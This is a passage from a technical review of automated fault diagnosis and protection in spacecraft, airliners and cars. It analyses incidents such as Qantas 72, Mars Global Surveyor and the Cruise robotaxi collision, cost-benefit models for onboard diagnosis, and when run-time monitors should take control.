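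Another check then wrongly reported a fault in flight computer 1. Each flight computer has two channels that calculate the same commands separately, so that a disagreement reveals a faulty computer. The channels read the sensors at slightly different moments, and the spike made their results differ. The system transferred computer 1's work to the other computers, which processed the same false data with the same algorithm. The nose dropped again less than three minutes after the first drop, though less sharply.

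Using the middle of the three readings, as the A330's computers did for most other measurements, would have excluded the spikes. Airbus used an average for angle of attack because of how air flows around the three sensors. On the Lufthansa flight, however, the middle reading would have come from a frozen vane. No voting rule works when most of the sensors are faulty and the faulty ones agree with each other.

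The ATSB lists several checks that would have prevented or reduced the upset, such as limiting how fast a reading can change or comparing the angle of attack with the aircraft's pitch. The pitch comparison would be a simple model-based check, broadly like those Airbus uses elsewhere in its flight controls. But the ATSB points out that every added check makes the software more complex and needs a reason, and nobody had identified a reason for these. Airbus had redesigned the algorithm after flight tests exposed a problem in the original, and the redesign introduced the flaw. Reviews, safety assessments, tests and simulations all missed it.

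This supports the view that verification is a serious obstacle to onboard diagnosis, since the algorithm was far simpler than a diagnosis engine.

Corrupted flight-control data was also involved in October 2025, when a JetBlue Airbus A320 flying from Cancún to Newark pitched down without a command and diverted to Tampa with injured passengers. The following month, Airbus announced that intense solar radiation could corrupt data critical to the flight controls on many A320-family aircraft, and airlines had to change software or hardware on thousands of them. The ATSB had considered a particle strike as a possible trigger for the 2008 spikes but did not have enough evidence to confirm or exclude it.

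### Responses that caused the damage

NASA's Mars Global Surveyor had worked for ten years when its own fault protection put it in a position it could not survive. *Mars Global Surveyor (MGS) Spacecraft Loss of Contact* (2007), a preliminary report by an internal review board, traces the loss to an update in September 2005. Controllers changed an antenna setting on the spacecraft's two redundant control systems, but entered it with slightly different precision on each. The difference was too small to matter, but when the team tried to remove it in June 2006, they wrote the correction to the wrong place in memory.

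This disabled the limits on how far the solar panels could turn and corrupted the antenna direction for contingency mode, the spacecraft's version of safe mode. Neither error had serious consequences until 2 November, when a routine command drove one solar panel against its mechanical stop. The fault protection treated the panel as stuck, switched to a backup drive controller and put the spacecraft in contingency mode, although the panel was moving freely again by then.

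The spacecraft's new attitude left one battery in direct sunlight. The battery overheated, and the power software treated this as overcharging and stopped charging it too early on every orbit. The other battery could not supply enough power alone, and both were probably empty within 12 hours. The antenna pointed away from Earth, so controllers could not see the problem. According to Electronic Design, the programmed response did not check whether the spacecraft's attitude was thermally dangerous.

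Of these cases, Mars Global Surveyor is the best argument for onboard diagnosis, because controllers could not help, the spacecraft had hours to find the problem, and its hardware was still usable at the start. A model that related battery temperature to sunlight and charging current could have distinguished overheating from overcharging. The remedy would have been to turn the battery away from the Sun.

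But Livingstone 2 could not have represented such continuous changes well. A simple rule might also have been enough, such as choosing another attitude if a battery overheats after the spacecraft enters safe mode. And if a diagnosis engine had taken the panel limits from the same corrupted memory, it would have started with a false model of the panel. The review board found that the team had followed its procedures, but that the procedures were not thorough enough to catch the errors.

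On the evening of 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a driverless robotaxi responded wrongly to a real collision. The car belonged to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. A human driver had hit a pedestrian and thrown her into the robotaxi's path. The robotaxi braked but hit her, and she ended up underneath. Exponent, an engineering firm hired by Cruise's lawyers to analyse the collision, found that the software had classified it as a side impact. The car therefore tried to pull over, and dragged the woman about 20 feet at up to 7.7 miles an hour.

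Pulling over is one way for an automated vehicle that cannot continue its trip to reach a minimal risk condition, the industry's term for a stable, stopped state. It gets a damaged car out of traffic, but this car had already stopped, and moving again was more dangerous than staying where it was. Exponent found that one of the car's cameras had the woman's legs in view from the impact until the final stop, but the software was not tracking her.

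A better model of the surroundings would still have included the pedestrian after the other sensors lost her. A cautious rule could have prevented the dragging even without locating her. A car that has just hit a person and cannot locate them should stay still until someone has checked. Cruise recalled its fleet in November 2023 and changed the software to keep cars stationary after more kinds of collision. Staying still can also be risky, for example on a railway crossing, so the rule needs exceptions.

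### What carries over to diagnosis engines

Most of the cases involved more than one kind of failure.

| Case | Missed fault | False fault | Wrong repair for a real event | Defective repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hitomi | Wrong bias estimate | Rotation of the satellite, error in the star tracker | None | Thrusters with wrong settings |
| Mars Global Surveyor | Corrupted settings | Stuck solar panel, overcharged battery | None | Attitude that overheated a battery, antenna pointing away from Earth |
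| ispace lander | Wrong altitude estimate | Failed rangefinder | None | None |
| Qantas 72 | Second spike in the data | Approaching stall, failed flight computer | None | None |
| Lufthansa 1829 | Two frozen vanes | Approaching stall, failed third vane | None | None |
| Cruise | Pedestrian under the car | None | Pulling over | None |

Except in the Cruise collision, each time the software missed a real fault, it also diagnosed one that didn't exist. This is partly because it had to decide which of two conflicting sources was wrong, and blaming the correct source meant trusting the incorrect one.

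A diagnosis engine that revises its candidate diagnoses has an advantage here, because the filters on Hitomi and the ispace lander kept excluding a sensor while evidence in its favour accumulated. However, the engine would need access to that evidence, and in both cases the wrong value was an estimate calculated by software. Livingstone's models described hardware. For it to find these errors, engineers would have had to model the estimating software as another component that could fail.

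Defective repairs would be as dangerous with a diagnosis engine as without one. Livingstone chose commands on the assumption that they would have the effects its model predicted. If it had diagnosed Hitomi correctly and then fired the thrusters, the wrong settings would still have spun the satellite apart. An engine could in principle detect that the rotation was speeding up instead of slowing, and stop the thrusters. It would have to do so quickly, because the wheels were already close to their limit. Testing the settings in the simulator before the upload would have been easier and cheaper.

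### Successful recoveries and missing rates

Automatic protection has also saved missions. On 4 July 2015, the main computer on NASA's New Horizons spacecraft became overloaded, ten days before the scheduled Pluto flyby. The fault protection switched to the backup computer and put the spacecraft in safe mode. Controllers prepared it to resume science within three days, and the flyby went ahead on schedule. A radio signal took about nine hours to travel to the spacecraft and back, so the switch had to happen on board. Like the Parker Solar Probe's safe modes, the switch did not require a detailed diagnosis.

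Fault handling had an earlier, less visible success on the A330 that later flew as Qantas 72. In September 2006, the same air data unit developed the same fault. The crew received false stall warnings for half an hour, but the ATSB found no report of any effect on the aircraft's path. Even on flight 72, in 2008, the algorithm filtered out almost all of the many spikes in angle of attack. Without the injuries on that flight, few people outside the airline and the manufacturers would have had reason to study how well the algorithm worked.

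Accident reports therefore cannot show how often automatic protection fails. If one system acts 500 times and causes five losses, and another acts ten times and also causes five losses, investigators would write five reports about each, even though the first causes a loss in 1% of its actions and the second in 50%. Calculating these rates requires a count of the actions that ended well, too.

The ATSB could estimate how often this flaw causes a pitch-down because airlines record flying hours. Flight 72 was the only known case in over 28 million hours on A330 and A340 aircraft, or less than 3.6 per 100 million hours. This estimate rests on a single event, so by the usual statistical methods the true rate could be more than five times higher or almost forty times lower. The rate also does not account for any stalls the same protection prevented, so it cannot be used to judge whether the protection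 did more good than harm.

Spacecraft records are better in one respect, because JPL's collection of safe-mode events includes many from which the spacecraft recovered. But the records don't establish what would have happened without safe mode. Some of those spacecraft would have been lost, and others had nothing seriously wrong with them. The harm automatic responses cause must be weighed against their benefits, but accident reports give only examples of that harm.

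The reports are also biased towards adding checks. After an accident, investigators can usually find a check that would have prevented it, because they know what happened. They have no list of the missions the check would have interrupted needlessly. Hitomi's designers left the sun sensor out of the safe-mode decision to avoid such interruptions, and ispace added its filter to protect the lander from a broken sensor. To judge whether either choice was reasonable on average, engineers would need a record of every reading the software rejected, including those it was right to reject.

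## Cost, benefit and risk calculations

A project manager has to weigh what flight experiments show a diagnosis engine can do against the cost of the software and the ways automatic responses have gone wrong in accident reports. In *Costs and Benefits of Model-based Diagnosis*, Kurien and R-Moreno (2008) broke this problem down into separate factors, and believed they were the first to do so. They consider where each cost, benefit and risk arises in development or operations, and whether model-based diagnosis makes it better or worse. They do not offer a way to measure every factor, but they identify several "disconnects" that they believe prevented adoption. They present their own case as an example of how honest expectations about a technology can differ from its effect on a customer's problems.

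Two years later, Kurien and Moreno suggested first estimating the most that a perfect system would have been worth to a mission already flown. Engineers then list the events that must occur before a real system provides any of that value, and use these as factors in calculating its expected value. If a perfect system would have been worth less than a real one costs, they don't need to estimate the rest.

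### From a fault to a benefit

Onboard diagnosis helps only if several things go right in sequence. A simple expression for its net value over a mission is

Net value = N × s × u × d × r × G − C − W × H

| Symbol | Meaning | Illustrative value |
|---|---|---|
| N | Number of faults during the mission | N × G = $9 million |
| G | Value saved by repairing one fault promptly | (see above) |
| s | Share of faults that the model covers | 0.5 |
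| u | Share of those that simpler protection does not already handle well | 0.5 |
| d | Probability of a correct diagnosis in time | 0.8 |
| r | Probability that a repair exists and works | 0.5 |
| C | Cost of modelling, testing and computing | to be compared with the benefit |
| W | Number of wrong actions | to be compared with the benefit |
| H | Harm from each wrong action | to be compared with the benefit |

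Each share is a fraction of the faults that passed the previous step, because the steps are not independent. For example, the faults that are easiest to model are often those a limit check already handles.

A hypothetical $500 million mission would lose 1.8% of its time to safe modes if it matched the average from the fitted JPL records. If every day of the mission is worth the same, a perfect system that averted every safe mode would be worth $9 million. The four shares multiply to 0.1, so a real system would save $900,000. At $250,000 a year, that would pay one engineer for less than four years to work on the model, the tests and the connection to the spacecraft. NASA spent $8 million on Remote Agent, although that also paid for a planner and an executive.

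These shares are guesses, but multiplying them shows which improvements would matter most. Perfect diagnosis would raise d from 0.8 to 1 and add only $225,000. Doubling the share of faults that the model covers would add $900,000, and so would doubling the share for which the spacecraft has a repair. Better tools could help the model cover more faults, since Livingstone 2 had to leave out systems that behave continuously, but they could not give the spacecraft spare parts.

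Kurien and Moreno identified their mistaken assumptions by applying this approach to the Mars Exploration Rovers, Spirit and Opportunity, which landed in January 2004. Two faults on the rovers show how the sequence can break. *Mars exploration rovers surface fault protection* (Neilson, 2005) describes both faults and the scripted protection that kept the rovers warm, in contact and charged enough to survive the night. In the first fault, Spirit's computer restarted repeatedly because its software could not handle the number of files in flash memory. The memory hardware was healthy, so a model of the rover's hardware would not have covered this fault, and s would have been zero.

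The second fault was a heater on Opportunity that stayed on and wasted energy. A diagnosis engine could probably have identified it, but the rover had no spare switch to turn the heater off. Operators eventually used a deeper overnight shutdown, which cut power to the heater and almost everything else. Diagnosis software could have chosen this shutdown only if engineers had already listed it as a possible repair. The shutdown also exposed an instrument to severe cold, and people had time to consider whether that was acceptable.

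The value of a repair also depends on how long the machine lasts. Spirit lost about two weeks to the memory problem, which was 16% of its planned 90-day mission but only about 0.6% of the six years it actually worked. Stancliff, Dolan and Trebi-Ollennu (2007) argue in *Planning to Fail* that such extreme reliability is expensive and that a rover can be too reliable for a given mission. Diagnosis has few chances to earn back its cost on rovers as reliable as Spirit and Opportunity, but it would have more faults to handle if mission designers accepted this argument and built cheaper rovers that failed more often.

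### False positives against saved time

The expression also subtracts the harm from wrong actions, which can exceed the benefit even if the software is free. Amini and colleagues estimated that spacecraft lose 4% of their time to safe modes and that autonomy could prevent half of those safe modes. If that also halved the lost time, a spacecraft would gain about 7.3 days a year. Livingstone 2 produced two false positives in 143 days on EO-1, or about five a year. At that rate, losing about 1.4 days to each false positive would cancel the whole gain.

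An average safe-mode outage lasts 4.3 days. If every false positive caused one, the spacecraft would lose about 22 days a year to gain 7.3. If the software instead switched to a spare unit, and each switch took ten minutes, the false positives would take up less than an hour a year. The same diagnosis engine could be harmful or useful depending on which responses it was allowed to trigger.

The calculation combines figures from different spacecraft, so it is only an example. The safe-mode estimates come mainly from missions to other planets and from space observatories, while EO-1 orbited the Earth. With the lower figure of 1.8% for lost time, a false positive could waste no more than about 15 hours. Engineers could have prevented both of EO-1's false positives by giving the software complete commands in the right order, but a larger model might have produced more of them.

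The counts are also too small to give reliable rates. Two false positives in 143 days are consistent with a true rate of about 0.6 to 18 a year, at 95% confidence, so the break-even loss per false positive could be anywhere from 12 days down to 10 hours. The absence of real faults leaves the fault rate uncertain too, since even 7.7 faults a year in the modelled components would give a 5% chance of seeing none in 143 days.

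### Building one machine or many

Modelling is mostly a one-time cost, so a manufacturer that builds hundreds of identical machines spends less on it per machine. *Using Value Assessment to Drive PHM System Development in Early Design*, by Hulse, Hoyle and colleagues, illustrates this with a model. PHM stands for prognostics and health management, a broader field that includes diagnosis and the prediction of future failures. The model compares five ways of handling one type of fault in 200 identical machines, each running for 25,000 hours, and assumes that an unhandled failure costs $16 million. The inputs are examples chosen to resemble aviation, not measurements.

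| Design | Share of faults handled | Cost to develop the feature | Net present value per machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 0 | $0 | −$249,000 |
| More frequent inspection | 50% | $10,000 | $396,000 |
| Maintenance when monitoring predicts a failure | 95% | $3 million | $989,000 |
| A spare that runs constantly | 99.9995% | $500,000 | $1,009,000 |
| Diagnosis with automatic recovery | 99.99% | $3 million | $1,026,000 |

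Net present value is the total of all costs and revenues, with later amounts counted at a discount. Diagnosis with recovery has a higher net present value than a spare, mainly because the spare adds weight and maintenance. But the difference is less than 2%, and small changes to the inputs reverse the ranking.

Their formula gives three break-even points, each assuming that everything else stays the same. Before development costs, diagnosis is worth about $30,000 more per machine than a spare, but it costs $2.5 million more to develop. The manufacturer therefore has to build at least 84 machines before diagnosis is the better choice. Diagnosis also loses its lead if it handles fewer than about 98.7% of faults, or if it produces false alarms more often than about once in 49,000 hours.

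The example is this sensitive to false alarms because each unnecessary recovery costs $100,000. Hulse and colleagues also examine a much worse case, with a false alarm every 2,000 hours. By their formula, the recovery system is then worth about $216,000 per machine, less than extra inspections are worth. Livingstone 2 on EO-1 had one false positive about every 1,700 hours.

A spacecraft project usually builds one or two vehicles, so these results suggest it would do better with spares. But other conditions in space favour diagnosis. Hulse and colleagues find that diagnosis does better when weight is costly or the machine is expensive to build, since both make a spare more expensive. Spares also do worse when one cause can disable all of them. These advantages would have to be large to justify diagnosis, because a project that builds one spacecraft pays the whole development cost.

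The semiconductor industry is a more favourable setting. In *Benefits and Costs of Model-Based Fault Diagnosis for Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment*, Pietersma and van Gemund (2007) studied diagnosis with ASML, the leading maker of lithography machines, which print circuit patterns onto silicon. They conclude that the technique has high potential in an industry that innovates quickly. Realising this potential at ASML would depend on the cost of modelling and on acceptance of diagnosis as part of a wider move to model-based engineering. Frequent redesign strengthens the case for a model because experience with old faults becomes less useful, but it also means that the model has to be kept up to date.

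Modelling may have become cheaper since then. TNO (2025), a Dutch applied research organisation, reports that it could build a sufficiently detailed diagnostic model of a realistic system with reasonable effort. That is not a cost figure, but it counts against the idea that modelling is always too expensive. TNO's tool uses error messages and other observations to calculate which components are most likely to be faulty and which tests would be most useful next. During design, it can also show which faults a machine's sensors would not distinguish.

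Another advantage of a factory machine over a spacecraft is that a technician can check the diagnosis and replace the part. A repair is nearly always available, and a wrong diagnosis wastes some time and perhaps a spare part, so r is close to 1 and H is small in the net-value expression. The ASML study therefore supports model-based diagnosis as a service tool more than it supports onboard self-repair.

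### Rare faults that end a mission

One objection to these calculations is that they mostly count lost days, while the best reason for onboard diagnosis is the rare fault that would otherwise end the mission. Suppose that missions cost $500 million each and that one in 100 is lost to a fault that diagnosis would catch but existing protection misses. Preventing these losses would be worth an average of $5 million per mission, more than five times the $900,000 gained in the example by shortening outages.

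An estimate from a single completed mission can easily miss the value of preventing an early loss. Spirit far outlived its planned mission, so a perfect diagnosis system could have saved it some time, but there was no early loss to prevent. An estimate for Mars Global Surveyor would include all the science it might have done after it was lost in November 2006. A fair average would include successful and lost missions in the proportions in which they occur.

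But software with the authority to save a spacecraft can also destroy one. In the example, software that causes the loss of one mission in 100 cancels the entire $5 million benefit. Spacecraft losses are too rare for flight experience to show whether the software is more likely to save a mission or destroy one. To show with 95% confidence that it destroys fewer than one mission in 100, space agencies would have to fly it on about 300 missions without such a loss. They would need to rely instead on analysis and simulation, which depend on the same knowledge of the spacecraft as the diagnosis model.

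A space agency might also reasonably consider losing a mission worse than losing the money it cost, for instance because the agency has waited decades for the opportunity. The model in *Programmatic risk analysis to search for life on Mars* allows for such preferences, because it divides a budget by maximising the expected value of a function that represents what the decision makers care about. If the function counts a lost mission as three times its cost, the value of averting a loss triples relative to that of saving a few days. The same weight applies to losses that the diagnosis software causes, so it favours diagnosis only if the software saves more missions than it destroys.

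That model also compares spending on reliability with spending on reserves for development problems and on better scientific equipment. Onboard diagnosis has to be worth more than these as well. A million dollars could instead pay for more testing of the existing fault protection, and that testing might catch errors like Hitomi's thruster settings.

The case for onboard diagnosis is stronger if the software can act only when the spacecraft is otherwise likely to be lost. When the batteries are running down and ground controllers cannot make contact, a wrong repair adds little harm. Engineers could restrict the diagnosis engine to such situations and leave all other faults to safe mode and ground controllers. They would still have to pay for the model and show that the software recognises these emergencies and does nothing the rest of the time, but false positives would matter far less.

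### When a monitor should take control

The same balance applies to a run-time monitor that can take control away from a learned controller. Without the monitor, the vehicle suffers the harm of every controller failure. With it, the vehicle avoids the failures that the monitor detects in time and the fallback handles successfully, but suffers some harm from unnecessary takeovers. The monitor therefore reduces total harm only if

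failure rate × share detected in time × share the fallback handles > false takeover rate × harm per false takeover

where the harm of a false takeover is a fraction of the average harm of a controller failure.

Suppose the controller fails once every 10,000 hours, the monitor detects 90% of failures in time, and the fallback handles 80% of those. The monitor also triggers an unnecessary takeover once every 100 hours. Over 10,000 hours, the fallback handles an average of 0.72 failures, and the monitor causes 100 unnecessary takeovers. The monitor therefore reduces total harm only if an unnecessary takeover does, on average, less than 0.72% of the harm of a controller failure. If one in 100 of these takeovers led to an accident as serious as a controller failure, the vehicle would be safer without the monitor.

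Perfect detection and a perfect fallback would raise the limit only from 0.72% to 1%. Reducing false takeovers to one every 1,000 hours would raise it to 7.2%. Designers usually do this by making the monitor less sensitive, so it misses more failures. But even if it detected only 60% of failures instead of 90%, the limit would be 4.8%, so the less sensitive monitor would still be much easier to justify.

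A better controller makes the monitor harder to justify. If the controller fails once in 100,000 hours and nothing else changes, the limit falls to 0.072%. A monitor that was useful for an early version of a controller can therefore become harmful as the controller improves, unless the monitor also makes fewer false takeovers.

The fallback may also perform differently after a real failure than after a false alarm. Real failures often happen in difficult conditions, where the fallback is less likely to succeed than it was in tests. False alarms usually happen in ordinary conditions, where a simple manoeuvre such as slowing down is fairly safe, although a car that brakes suddenly on a motorway may be hit from behind. Designers therefore need to measure the fallback's success separately for real and false alarms.

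When failures are rare, most of a monitor's alarms can be false, as with fault detectors trained on telemetry. Suppose a controller fails on 1% of its tasks, and the monitor raises an alarm on 95% of the failures and 5% of the successful tasks. In 10,000 tasks, it detects 95 of the 100 failures and raises 495 false alarms, so only 16% of its alarms are genuine.

It can still be right to act on an alarm that is probably false. In this example, taking over at every alarm is worthwhile if the harm from an unnecessary takeover is less than about a fifth of the benefit from a necessary one. An aircraft's monitor might meet this standard if it responds by showing the pilots a warning, but would be much less likely to if it switched off a function they were using.

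One improvement is to act only when two monitors agree. If their errors were independent, both would detect about 90 of the 100 failures and both would raise a false alarm about 25 times, so 78% of the alarms they agreed on would be genuine. But monitors that use the same sensors or rely on the same assumption tend to be wrong at the same time, as the two frozen vanes were on the Lufthansa flight.

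### Monitors that may be perfect

*Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) explains why engineers cannot assume that two programs that each fail once in 1,000 demands will fail together only once in a million. Some situations are harder than others, so when one program fails, the situation is more likely to be a hard one, and the other program is more likely to fail too.

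One approach is to pair a complex program with one so simple that it may be perfect, meaning that it will never have a critical failure, however long it runs. Whether the simple program is perfect depends on its design and does not change from one demand to the next. Assessors estimate the probability that it is imperfect and multiply this by the complex program's probability of failure. The result is an upper limit on the chance that both fail.

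The idea came from the protection system of Sizewell B, a British nuclear power plant. Its main shutdown system has about 100,000 lines of software, too many for anyone to claim that it contains no errors. The backup is simpler and does not depend on software, and either can shut the reactor down. In an example with two software systems, Littlewood and Rushby suppose that the complex one fails once in 1,000 demands and that the simple one has a 1% chance of being imperfect. Multiplying these gives one failure in 100,000 demands. They add another one in 100,000 for causes that affect both systems, such as a mistake in the requirements, which doubles the total to two in 100,000.

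Assessors will also be uncertain about the two probabilities. *Conservative Reasoning about the Probability of Failure on Demand* (Littlewood and Povyakalo, 2013) gives a cautious rule for combining these uncertainties. If an assessor is 95% confident that the complex program fails less than once in 10,000 demands, and 90% confident that the simple one has less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of being imperfect, they can be at least 85% confident that the pair fails less than once in 100 million demands. *Modeling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system* (Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues) later extended the approach to a simple program that is only "quasi-perfect".

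For a controller with a monitor, Littlewood and Rushby derive an upper limit on the risk per unit of time:

Risk ≤ c₁ × (M₁ + F × P₁) + c₂ × (M₂ + A × P₂)

The first part covers missed failures. c₁ is the harm from a missed failure, F is the failure rate of the controller, and P₁ is the probability that the monitor has a flaw that can make it miss a failure. M₁ is the rate of missed failures due to parts the controller and monitor share, such as sensors. The second part covers false alarms in the same way. P₂ is the probability that the monitor has a flaw that can cause false alarms, and A is the false alarm rate of a monitor with such a flaw.

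If the controller fails once in 10,000 hours and P₁ is one in 1,000, then F × P₁ is one missed failure in 10 million hours. The monitor in the earlier example, which missed 10% of failures, would miss one in 100,000 hours. But if a shared sensor causes one missed failure in a million hours, M₁ is ten times F × P₁, and further proof that the monitor is perfect would make little difference.

Assessors need stronger evidence about false alarms because the monitor alone creates this risk. Littlewood and Rushby conclude that either a false alarm must do little harm or P₂ must be very low, perhaps one in a million. Extensive testing without a false alarm would lower A, and a P₂ of about one in 1,000 might then be enough.

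Few diagnosis engines could support such a claim. Livingstone combined a large search program with a model that engineers knew to be incomplete. A neural network used as a monitor has no short set of rules to prove correct. For these systems, designers have to measure how often the monitor misses failures and raises false alarms, then determine whether it does more good than harm. They can apply Littlewood and Rushby's method to a simple check that guards the complex software.

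An airliner incident shows the limits of even a perfect monitor. In February 2005, an Airbus A340 flying from Hong Kong to London diverted to Amsterdam after two of its engines ran out of fuel, although other tanks still had plenty. The computer that controlled fuel transfer between tanks had calculated the right commands but could no longer send them. A separate device checked for low fuel, but the warning computer discarded its signal unless both fuel control computers had failed, so the warning depended on the system it was supposed to check. Littlewood and Rushby suggest that the designers did this to avoid false alarms.

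Monitoring how the fuel was distributed among the tanks would have revealed the problem much earlier in the flight and would probably have caused few false alarms. Even a false alarm would have done little harm, because the pilots would only have had to work through their usual checks.

In May 1997, a false alarm blanked the pilots' main instrument displays for a while as they tried to regain control of American Airlines flight 903, an Airbus A300 that had stalled several times in succession. The aircraft was rolling at more than 40 degrees per second. One of its monitors treated any roll rate above that threshold as physically implausible, and therefore as a sign of a faulty data connection, so it reset the connection.

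The monitor worked as specified, so proving its software correct would not have prevented this. Its designers had chosen a poor indicator of a faulty connection. Littlewood and Rushby doubt that anyone could have built a much better monitor within the limits of that subsystem. They suggest, among other alternatives, more sophisticated diagnosis that combines the available sensor data, for example through analytic redundancy. A model that related roll rate to the other flight data could have detected the stall and left the displays on.

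## Aircraft and cars that use model-based diagnosis

Airliners and cars routinely run software that compares the machine's behavior with a model, but this software is much simpler than Livingstone. Each program checks for a short list of faults, usually by calculating a residual, and responds as engineers specified beforehand. None searches through combinations of component modes. Their success still helps to show when diagnosis is worth the effort.

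### Oscillating control surfaces on the A380

An airliner steers with movable surfaces on its wings and tail. On a modern Airbus, a flight control computer sends a command for each surface, a hydraulic actuator moves the surface into position, and sensors measure where it is. If an electronic part in this loop fails, it can produce a spurious oscillating signal that makes the surface swing back and forth. The signal may add to the normal command or replace it. If it replaces the command, the computer loses control of that actuator.

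These faults are very rare, but the oscillation can put heavy loads on the structure. Engineers have to assume that the aircraft will experience any oscillation that its software can't detect and stop. If the loads are too high, the engineers reinforce the structure, and the aircraft carries the extra weight for its whole life. Software that detects smaller oscillations sooner can therefore save fuel.

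The time limit for detection is measured in oscillations rather than seconds. If the limit were three oscillations, the software would have three seconds to detect a fault at 1 hertz but only 0.3 seconds at 10 hertz. Faster signals matter little because the actuator can't follow them.

The A380's monitor simulates each actuator while the real one is moving. Its model is based on an equation for the speed of the actuator's rod:

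v = V₀ × √[(ΔP − F/S) / (ΔP_ref + K × V₀²/S)]

V₀ is the rod's speed with no load, which depends on how far the surface is from its commanded position. ΔP is the hydraulic pressure, ΔP_ref is the pressure needed for full speed, S is the piston's area, and F is the force of the air on the surface. K represents the drag of a second actuator attached to the same surface, which normally follows passively.

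Airbus simplified the equation for the A380 by setting F to zero and treating ΔP and K as constants. The software could have estimated them from the airspeed, the flap setting and other measurements, but losing one of those measurements might then have disabled the monitor.

The simplification makes the model less accurate when a surface moves quickly. *A sliding mode observer approach to oscillatory fault detection in commercial aircraft* (Keijzer, Engelbrecht and colleagues, 2023) gives typical values from a test problem that Airbus helped to create. With those values and V₀ at 50 millimetres per second, varying only the hydraulic pressure across its possible range gives predicted speeds from about 40 to 56 millimetres per second.

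The monitor subtracts the simulated position from the measured one to get the residual, then filters it into several frequency bands. In each band, it counts how often the residual alternately crosses a positive and a negative threshold. A sudden manoeuvre might cause a single crossing, while repeated alternating crossings indicate an oscillation. Counting also takes very little computing. Keijzer and colleagues say that a Fourier transform, the usual way of finding frequencies, would be too demanding for the computers available.

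The model's errors limit the monitor's sensitivity. In one recording from a healthy A380, the residual for one of the elevators, the surfaces that pitch the aircraft up and down, often exceeded 0.3° during the first five minutes, when the commands were changing rapidly. A threshold of 0.3° would have caused many false alarms, so the monitor needs a higher one and misses smaller oscillations.

When the monitor confirms a fault, the flight control computer makes the faulty actuator passive and the second actuator takes over. This is a very simple kind of self-repair. The response is the same whichever part of the loop has failed, so the software doesn't need to find the cause. After a false alarm, the aircraft still flies normally, but that control surface has lost its backup.

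Airbus tested the monitor in simulators and for several hundred flight hours on four A380s. Its developers reported that it covered all the required oscillations without false alarms. Real faults are rare, so the evidence for detection must come mainly from simulated ones. But simulation is more convincing here than it was for Livingstone, because the monitor has to recognise only one kind of fault in a device that Airbus can test on the ground.

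### Better models and lighter aircraft

A more accurate model allows a lower threshold. Later software estimates F and K during flight, instead of treating them as fixed, by comparing its predictions with the measured position. This makes the residual smaller, and the software can count oscillations as before. Keijzer and colleagues say that filters of this type are part of current industrial practice and that a certified version is used on the Airbus A350. *Turning model-based FDIR theory into practice for aerospace and flight-critical systems* (Zolghadri, 2017) reports that one of the monitors Zolghadri developed with Airbus has flown on the A350 since January 2015.

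Airbus also looked for new fault-detection methods through ADDSAFE, a European research project that ran from 2009 to 2012. According to the project's *Final Report Summary* on CORDIS, the European Union's database of research projects, Airbus's aircraft already detected all the faults in the study. The aim was to detect them sooner or at smaller amplitudes so that the structure could be lighter.

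The project's teams produced 14 designs. Airbus had planned to test two on its own equipment but chose five because they needed little computing power and looked promising. The tests used real flight control computers and actuators, and Airbus paid for an extra round of development. Airbus's interest is better evidence of practical value than a successful demonstration, though weaker evidence than adoption would be.

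Zolghadri describes a later monitor for runaways, in which a control surface moves away from its commanded position and may not stop until it reaches the end of its travel. The software predicts each position of the surface from the previous position and a recent command:

predicted position = a × previous position + b × command

The software continually adjusts a and b to fit the measurements. While the surface responds to commands, those commands help predict its position and b stays above zero. During a runaway, the commands no longer affect the surface, so b falls towards zero and the software raises an alarm. But if the commands barely change, the measurements contain too little information to estimate b. The software can check for this and stop updating its estimates until there is more movement.

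This monitor used about 0.1% of the flight computer's processing time, 4.5 times as much as the existing method. In tests on recorded A350 and A380 flights with added faults, it detected every runaway in time and raised no false alarms. But Airbus was still evaluating it in 2017, and Zolghadri found few real applications of advanced diagnosis in aerospace generally. He attributes the small number partly to the years of testing that any change to a proven system requires, and partly to methods that work well on average but poorly in unusual flight conditions. Engineers also need to be able to tune a method themselves, so a simple method they understand may work better than a sophisticated one they can't adjust.

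The possible weight saving also depends on whether structural engineers trust the software. Keijzer and colleagues, who include an Airbus engineer, argue that designers will remove reinforcements only if they have a mathematical guarantee that the software will detect the relevant faults. Their own method provides this guarantee as long as the actuator stays within the assumed limits. It needs only 120 arithmetic operations per check and won an international competition based on the Airbus test problem. They also checked it for false alarms on two hours of data from fault-free flights. Two hours without an alarm would be consistent with a true false-alarm rate of up to 1.5 an hour at 95% confidence, so the proof and the simulations are much stronger evidence for the method.

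Airbus has tried detecting faults from patterns in flight data instead of using a physical model. In *A Data-Driven Approach to Detect Faults in the Airbus Flight Control System*, Goupil, Urbano and Tourneret (2016) give the same reason: detecting oscillations earlier could reduce weight.

ADDSAFE also studied what happens when two of an aircraft's three matching sensors fail at once. CORDIS describes this as extremely improbable, which manufacturers have to demonstrate for certification, so the project treated better detection as an optional improvement. But frozen angle-of-attack sensors had already contributed to the Perpignan crash, and on Lufthansa flight 1829 the flight computers later rejected a working sensor because two frozen ones agreed. Detecting such shared faults might be more valuable than reducing weight further, but a designer who accepts the probability estimate has little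 reason to include it.

### Self-repair in flight control

Software can switch to a second actuator only if the aircraft has one. If the aircraft loses a whole control surface, the software can still try to steer with the others. NASA tested this on an F-15 fighter in late 1989 and early 1990. *Flight demonstration of a self repairing flight control system* describes software meant to measure battle damage and immediately adjust the commands to the remaining surfaces. Fighters suit this approach because their control surfaces are powerful enough for violent manoeuvres, so they have force to spare in ordinary flight.

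The tests simulated damage to a stabilator, one of the F-15's movable horizontal tail surfaces, so the pilots could return to normal control if the software made things worse. The system also diagnosed faults for maintenance crews. Some faults appear only under the forces of flight, so technicians can't reproduce them on the ground. A diagnosis made in the air could spare them a long search, even if the aircraft never used it to change its controls.

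NASA later tested a neural network on a modified F-15, the NF-15B. In 2006, the network learned during flight from the difference between the aircraft's expected and actual responses, and adjusted the flight controls without needing to diagnose a fault. *Flight Test Results from the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Project* (Bosworth and Williams-Hayes, 2007) describes tests in which the flight control system held one stabilator still to simulate a failure. Pilots then flew in formation with another aircraft, which requires precise control, with and without the network.

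In the tests, the network generally improved the aircraft's response in pitch, but it also made the aircraft prone to pilot-induced oscillation in roll, where the pilot's corrections keep making the motion worse. This kind of learned controller is also difficult to approve because its behaviour changes during the flight. Engineers have to test the version that takes off and also show that every change it might learn is safe.

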